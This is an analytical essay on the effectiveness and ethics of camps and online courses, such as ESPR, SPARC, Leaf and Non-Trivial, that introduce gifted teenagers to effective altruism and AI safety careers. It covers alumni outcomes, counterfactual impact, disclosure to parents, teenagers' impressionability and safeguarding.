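Most of what is known about the camps' alumni comes from people who happened to know some of them. Buck knew "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni who had gone on to work directly on important causes. Ryan Carey replied that he could not think of any alumni of these camps or SHIC in the UK or the European Union who were working full time on EA. Owen Cotton-Barratt then mentioned at least a couple of people at the Future of Humanity Institute, but did not know whether the programs had made the difference. Kulveit, responding for ESPR, said that its first students, who were 16 to 19 in 2016, should mostly still be studying, and that the camp was not trying to maximize the number who joined EA.

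That was a good answer in 2020, but those first European students are now in their mid to late twenties, and SPARC's first class is about 30. A simple count of what they do for a living would now be informative, even without a comparison group. Nuño Sempere spent two to four months working out how to evaluate the camp. In *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, he wrote that there wasn't much evidence and discussed how a randomized trial might supply some.

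The best-known case is Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher on ESPR's staff, who first attended the camp at 17. In the discussion of Buck's essay, Nanda said the camp "significantly increased my expected lifetime impact". One case like this could justify many summer camps if the camp was decisive, but a mathematically gifted student interested in such questions had other ways to find AI risk work. SPARC's organizers wrote on Manifund that their alumni have founded valuable companies and published notable research, but they gave no numbers and did not say how much of this concerned AI risk.

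Early alumni may also be a poor guide to the current camps. Evan Chen, a SPARC student in 2013 and 2014 and a counselor in 2015, wrote an account of the camp called *Things SPARC*. In 2018 Chen added a warning that SPARC had since "changed direction substantially".

Non-Trivial has published more. In 2024, 164 former fellows and finalists answered its impact survey, a response rate of 36 percent. The organization combined this with an exit survey of that summer's students. The 2024 fellows rated both their likelihood of recommending the program and its help in taking action at 9.0 out of 10, and how much they expected to stay in touch with friends from the program at 7.5. Leaf and Non-Trivial reported similar scores in 2026, including 9.2 for fellows' willingness to recommend the fellowship.

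Students clearly like these programs, but that doesn't show that the programs change their careers. Hurford also warned that high-achieving teenagers often want the approval of authority figures and may endorse ideas, even enthusiastically, that they don't hold very strongly. Non-Trivial wrote that its students usually face "a multi-year lag" before they can help solve the problems it cares about, and that this makes its impact hard to assess. Open Philanthropy had said much the same about SPARC in 2016.

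By 2026 Leaf and Non-Trivial had traced more than 500 recent alumni. More than 40 had named roles as staff, organizers or fellows at EA or AI safety organizations, which is about 8 percent if all of them were among those traced. The number doing AI risk work is probably lower, because the list of organizations includes biosecurity groups, a charity that promotes giving and several university EA clubs, as well as Redwood Research, which does AI safety research, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Leaf alone graduated 684 students in 2026, and the two organizations did not explain how they chose whom to trace. Alumni with public roles are easier to find, so they may be overrepresented.

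Programs for older people have much higher percentages. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, based on more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, found that about 80 percent now work in the field. Most people who apply to such a fellowship are already interested in AI safety, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that the fellowships are ten times as effective as Leaf and Non-Trivial.

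Atlas had the most money to spend on each student, but Vollmer wrote in the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* that Atlas had succeeded less than he had hoped. He mentioned a "thorough evaluation of our program impacts" but gave no figures from it.

### How many would have gone anyway

A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants went on to do and what they would have done without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 500 alumni hold roles in EA or AI safety, and that 25 of them would have held such roles anyway. The program then accounts for 15 people, or 3 percent of its alumni, rather than all 40, or 8 percent. Nobody knows how many would have held such roles anyway, and if the number were 38, the program would account for only two people.

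The raw figure overstates the program's effect because the program selects students who are already more likely to enter this work. Almost no ordinary teenagers do, so a comparison with them would attribute all 40 alumni's careers to the program. The right comparison is with equally gifted and interested students who did not attend. In the example, 5 percent of those students would have found such roles on their own.

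The real percentage could well be large. More than half of the Leaf and Non-Trivial alumni who reported where they study are at Ivy League universities or others in the global top ten, and few people would credit a short online course with getting them in. Alumni would also be most likely to encounter effective altruism later at those universities. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact that respondents attributed to all EA groups.

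Programs for adults have the same problem. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 AI safety training programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Thomas-Walters also asked whether employers would otherwise have found someone equally good. If five of the 15 people in the example took jobs that equally capable candidates would have filled, the field gained ten workers, since the displaced candidates presumably did something else.

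Counting how many people a program adds to the field can also understate its effect. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster. In the example, some of the 25 who would have arrived anyway might have taken two years longer without the program. Others in the discussion argued that a few exceptional people do most of the good in any cohort, so one additional researcher of that kind could matter more than the other 14. This is plausible, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, exceptional people are also the most likely to enter the field without a program.

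### Whether students can help in time

All of this assumes that teenagers will have time to become useful. Open Philanthropy's respondents typically took two to four years from first hearing about the ideas to being noticed by its advisers, and most were already university age when they started. A student who attended ESPR at 17 in summer 2026 will probably finish a first degree around 2030.

Some people in the field doubt that there is that much time. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that "we only have a few years, on median," before artificial general intelligence arrives, and gave this as a reason not to admit MATS fellows at random for a study. If that estimate is right, by the time these students graduate, or soon afterwards, AI may be able to do much of the technical research they hope to do.

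Buck had considered a milder version of this problem in 2020. If each year of delay makes a person's work 10 percent less valuable, recruiting someone four years younger is worth about 66 percent as much (0.9 to the fourth power). Buck thought lower recruiting costs and other advantages could make up for that. Someone who shares Kidd's expectations should use a much steeper discount. At 50 percent a year, again only as an illustration, the younger recruit is worth about 6 percent as much, and no plausible saving on recruitment would make up the difference. Vollmer and other Atlas staff had reached a similar conclusion when they closed their program in 2023.

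Such forecasts could easily be wrong, though. Kidd's estimate of a few years is a median, so there are about even odds that it will take longer. If progress is slower, today's students could enter the field in time to be useful.

A few students also contribute early. One Atlas fellow worked on a plan for an international body to verify AI and gave some of the credit to the program's teaching on advanced AI. The plan formed part of a report for the United Nations' disaster risk office. Leaf and Non-Trivial say their alumni's achievements include writing AI legislation that became state law. Neither example comes with an estimate of how many other students did something similar.

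People who expect AI to transform research within a few years have more reason to invest in adults who can start now. But the field may not need more beginners, even if they are adults. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from AI safety research programs in 2026. Żurek found that the field was short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and today's 17-year-olds are many years away from those jobs.

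## Whether it is right to recruit minors toward AI risk work

The more careers these programs change, the more it matters how they do it. If they change hardly any, recruiting teenagers through them is at worst a waste of money. Most of the public criticism comes from people inside effective altruism and the rationalist community, including former students. They worry about what families know beforehand, how easily teenagers absorb demanding ideas, how hard it is to leave a close community, and whether students are safe.

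### What families know beforehand

ESPR tells students and parents that its subject is "how to work things out and make good decisions". In their FAQ, the organizers list AI last among six topics and name Carina Initiatives as the funder, but they don't mention effective altruism or AI risk. PAIR's FAQs include an entry headed "Who is running this and how is it funded?", but the entry covers only who runs the program.

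The earlier funders were more open about hoping to interest students in effective altruism and AI risk. A former SPARC student who recommended the camp on LessWrong wrote that people around CFAR started it "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA", though its focus had since broadened. (AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The student was probably repeating what others had said, but the account fits the 2015 grant proposal, which included AI safety careers. In CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), the staff offered to explain why they did "a lot of recruiting/education for AI alignment research" and why they wouldn't be happy doing only that. CFAR still sponsored SPARC then, but no longer ran ESPR.

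Defenders can fairly answer that nobody hid any of this. SPARC's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016), the grant notice that mentions AI risk, before the foundation published it. The curriculum is broad, and a student who becomes a chemist hasn't broken any promise. Kulveit has also said that ESPR does not try to maximize the number of students who join EA.

So the programs were not secretive, but a parent could still easily miss the connection, because the grant notices are in the records of a foundation that no longer funds the camps. CFAR also helped run workshops on AI risk for adult computer scientists, and a former staff member recalled that the website described them as recruitment programs for MIRI. Those workshops were part of a hiring process, which the camps never were, but it is odd that adults got a plainer explanation than minors did.

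The objection applies most strongly to SPARC in the years when its donors wanted to interest students in AI risk. It is weaker for ESPR today, because Carina's stated mission is about mathematical talent. Leaf and Non-Trivial tell students openly that they want them to do good. Leaf's *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* promises to prepare teenagers to have "a positive impact" at university and in their careers. On a forum for effective altruists, Leaf and Non-Trivial were more specific and invited organizations to come to them when recruiting. They also reported that a question on their application forms had brought more than 15,000 newsletter subscriptions to six organizations, including 80,000 Hours. Most applicants don't get a place, so many of the subscribers probably never took a selective course. Signing up for a newsletter is harmless, but a 15-year-old may not realize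 that the application form also serves as outreach for other groups.

One participant in a discussion of CFAR's workshops pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased, though others trust them more. Still, parents can't weigh a purpose they don't know about. ESPR could largely meet this objection by adding a sentence to its FAQ saying that several of its staff work on AI safety and would be pleased if some students did too.

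### How easily teenagers absorb demanding ideas

Neel Nanda, who says he benefited greatly from ESPR and now helps staff it, has written that outreach to high school students feels "more ethically questionable" than outreach to university students. He thought younger students were more impressionable, especially around people they respected, but admitted that any age limit was somewhat arbitrary. He also knew people who had "pretty negative experiences", much more often with the rationality side of the community than with effective altruism.

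In the essay Nanda was answering, Buck had listed much the same trait as an advantage, writing that younger people might be easier to win over because they have "lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". That may be true, but it is a poor reason to recruit them. If students join because they can't yet tell a good argument from a confident speaker, the program has taken advantage of the weakness it is supposed to correct. Several readers also disliked the word "convert", which Buck defended as standard marketing terminology.

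Interviews with people who had been effective altruists in high school give some idea of the possible benefits and harms. In about eighth grade, one interviewee, now a professor, found Peter Singer's argument that ignoring distant people in need is like walking past a child drowning in a pond. The argument influenced the professor's education and career, but the professor still worried "at least a little" about promoting EA in high schools. The professor said that people under about 25 are still trying to find themselves, are prone to "fairly wild extremism", and could become quite unhappy if they took the lesson about maximizing the good too far.

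Buck also worried that some people lose interest in intellectual hobbies after discovering effective altruism. They might stop doing mathematics for fun, for example, because AI safety seems more important. He worried too that rationalist ideas can leave people feeling alienated from society and less willing to put up with dull schoolwork that would help them later. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR when it started the European camp, has described similar problems among adults. Salamon said that an urge to be relevant to AI safety caused some of them a lot of fear, and admitted to harming people by trying to work through such things with them, though mostly outside CFAR's ordinary workshops.

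Other interviewees were glad to have started young. One found the ideas at 13 through Harry Potter fan fiction popular among rationalists and thought life would have been much worse without them. Another had been sad for years about having few friends and now had many, nearly all of them effective altruists. A third argued that "morally serious teens will find something to motivate them", such as climate activism or socialism, so effective altruists might as well offer an alternative. Many respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey also wished they had known about effective altruism before choosing a degree. Peter Hurford thought this was one of the best reasons to reach students early, but on reflection he wasn't sure what he would have done differently.

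The interviews are better evidence about the ideas than about the camps. The interviewer spoke to only a handful of people and, like Open Philanthropy's survey, missed those who considered the ideas but didn't pursue them. The interviewees also mostly found the ideas on their own, through a podcast, blog posts or, in the professor's case, a textbook from a lawn sale. None of those quoted mentioned a camp. A teenager can close an upsetting blog more easily than they can step back from a dozen admired adults staying in the same house.

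The same difficulty came up in replies to Nanda. One reader argued that teenagers will pick up somebody's values anyway, so effective altruists should share theirs carefully. Another answered that the strength of the influence matters, and that most teenagers never experience anything so deliberate. The second seems right about a residential camp, but much less so about a course of mostly weekly worksheets.

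None of this shows that many students come to harm, and it would be strange to keep able 17-year-olds away from moral philosophy or a serious debate about AI. The concern is more about how adults teach these subjects. One organizer, who had run Yale's EA group and taught high school students, suggested that programs should cover how to keep altruism sustainable and why other activities are valuable, and thought the risks of teaching rationality alone outweighed the benefits. That view counts against ESPR and SPARC, whose main subject is rationality, though they also teach plenty of mathematics and leave students free time for activities with no larger purpose.

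### Depending on one community

A student who enjoys one of these programs may later find friends, mentors, funding and a job among people who all know each other. Leaf and Non-Trivial say they have made more than 1,500 individual referrals of alumni to organizations they consider high-impact, and hundreds more through their alumni communities on Discord. They also employed 42 young adults, many of whom used the experience to get or improve positions at similar organizations or in university EA and AI safety groups. At Atlas, a $50,000 scholarship also gave students a financial reason to stay on good terms with the staff.

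These ties are useful, but they can make it harder to leave. A young researcher who comes to doubt the case for AI risk, or falls out with a mentor, could lose friends and job prospects at the same time. Salamon described adults who felt their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept working at CFAR, MIRI or a similar organization, and who were afraid of losing jobs that most people would have quit.

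One of the former teenage effective altruists interviewed left home at 17, lived near many people from the EA and rationalist communities at 18, and said that life "immediately improved a lot". The interviewee favored getting involved early, but thought that having no other community was "near-universally bad".

Young musicians, athletes and mathematicians also tend to find their friends and mentors in one place, and few people think that orchestras should stop accepting teenagers. Without a circle of effective altruists, a lonely student might have very few friends. Most students also have options outside the EA community. They return to their families and schools after ten days, and alumni of the online programs have won Fulbright and Goldwater awards, which don't depend on that community. But a student who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe might feel guilty about quitting and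 leaving humanity in danger, which a violinist who quits usually doesn't.

The objection about dependence is therefore weaker against ten days at camp than against what can follow, such as alumni networks, shared housing, grants and referrals. Salamon suspected that CFAR's workshops had been best for people who "passed through briefly" and kept other influences in their lives. Programs could help alumni keep such influences by introducing them to employers and mentors with no connection to effective altruism.

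### Safeguarding at the camps

Apart from the minimum age of 16, ESPR's published precautions deal mainly with travel and emergencies, such as airport pickups and first aid. PAIR gives families the same assurances, although a 16-year-old there may share a house with students as old as 21. A parent would also want to know how the organizers check staff and volunteers, whether an adult may be alone with a student, and whom a student can tell about a problem with a member of staff.

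Those questions matter because of an incident at ESPR in 2017, when CFAR helped run the camp. According to CFAR's 2019 account of its dealings with a volunteer there, many of its staff already thought the volunteer was sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms, but they let the volunteer work with minors anyway. The volunteer invited a student under 18 to leave camp early and come along to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff intervened to stop the plan, but the student had already decided not to go.

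CFAR stopped inviting the volunteer to youth programs but not to all its events. In January 2018 one of the volunteer's former partners brought allegations of abuse to a panel CFAR had set up, and the panel recommended against a ban. CFAR changed its mind only in September, after others published allegations that it came to consider credible. It then told ESPR students and their parents about the allegations, roughly a year after the camp. CFAR believes that no students came to harm, and the student who received the invitation agrees.

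The staff who intervened did their job, but the camp should not have needed them to. CFAR said it had spent a lot of time on its curriculum and little on vetting volunteers and guests. It later adopted policies that made it easier for staff to veto invitations and raise concerns. Some critics thought CFAR's first statements understated its mistakes and that six months was too long to wait for the full account. Another called the episode "a terrible track record" and opposed more outreach to high school students without good assurance that organizers had learned from it.

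The incident happened nine years ago, and ESPR has had a different director and legal entity since 2019, so it would be unfair to assume that FABRIC vets people as casually as CFAR did. However, ESPR, Leaf and Non-Trivial do not appear to have published safeguarding policies. All three may have internal rules, and Non-Trivial covered safeguarding in its 2024 review, but families can't easily compare their procedures with those of other organizations.

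Some comparable organizations do publish their rules. The Sutton Trust is a British charity that runs programs for teenagers. Its *Young Person Safeguarding Policy* (2024) cites British child protection law and a code of practice for out-of-school settings, and its procedures also cover participants over 18. Apart Research (2025), an AI safety organization, requires written permission from parents before a minor can take part, and promises them a clear description of the program, including how mentoring works and who supervises it. Apart Research's example suggests that a small organization in this field can manage the paperwork.

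The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2021) asked anyone planning EA, longtermist or rationality programs for high school students to contact its community health team, because work with this age group carries extra risks. It offered advice but thought the risks did not normally justify significantly changing, delaying or shrinking a project. That is reasonable if organizers take precautions from the start, but less so if a program has to grow more slowly to check its staff properly.

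### What a clean record can miss

Leaf and Non-Trivial reported an "excellent safety record" for Non-Trivial's 2026 Research Foundations Program. No one reported harm from the content, ideology or interactions between people in its feedback forms or its anonymous form. This is more than the camps have published, and an anonymous form is a sensible precaution. But the statement covers only that February and March course, not the longer summer fellowship.

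The 417 students who finished the course are too few for an absence of reports to rule out harm. If the true rate of harm were 0.7 percent and every harmed student reported it, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of receiving no reports. If only one in five reported it, the chance would be the same with a true rate of 3.6 percent. Another 115 accepted students did not finish. Most were probably busy or bored, but anyone who left because of a bad experience would be in this group and may never have filled in a form.

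Satisfied students can also miss problems. The student at ESPR in 2017 doesn't believe the invitation did any harm, so a form that asked about harm might not have revealed the problem, even though CFAR considered the volunteer's behavior a clear ethical violation. Some effects, such as anxiety about AI or regret over a choice of degree, may take years to appear. Students who hope for a place on the summer fellowship or a job in the field have a reason not to complain, especially if they doubt that the form is anonymous.

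Few independent accounts exist to fill some of these gaps. Detailed criticism of ESPR by former students is hard to find, and established news organizations don't appear to have covered the camp recently. People have argued more about CFAR's workshops for adults. One critic said several staff members had put other agendas ahead of participants' interests, which CFAR's leadership denied. The dispute is weak evidence about ESPR, a camp for teenagers that CFAR no longer runs.

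Residential camps and online courses also need different protections. At ESPR, students sleep in a country house with staff they have just met, often in a foreign country, so vetting and rules about private contact matter most. Living together also lets a dozen adults notice when a student is upset or a colleague is behaving badly, as some did in 2017. Online students stay at home, which removes most of the physical danger, but they can be as young as 14, and parents and staff might not see their private messages. Non-Trivial also has hundreds of students at a time, so a quiet student in distress is easier to overlook. Its staff need rules about private messages and a way to follow up with students who stop participating.
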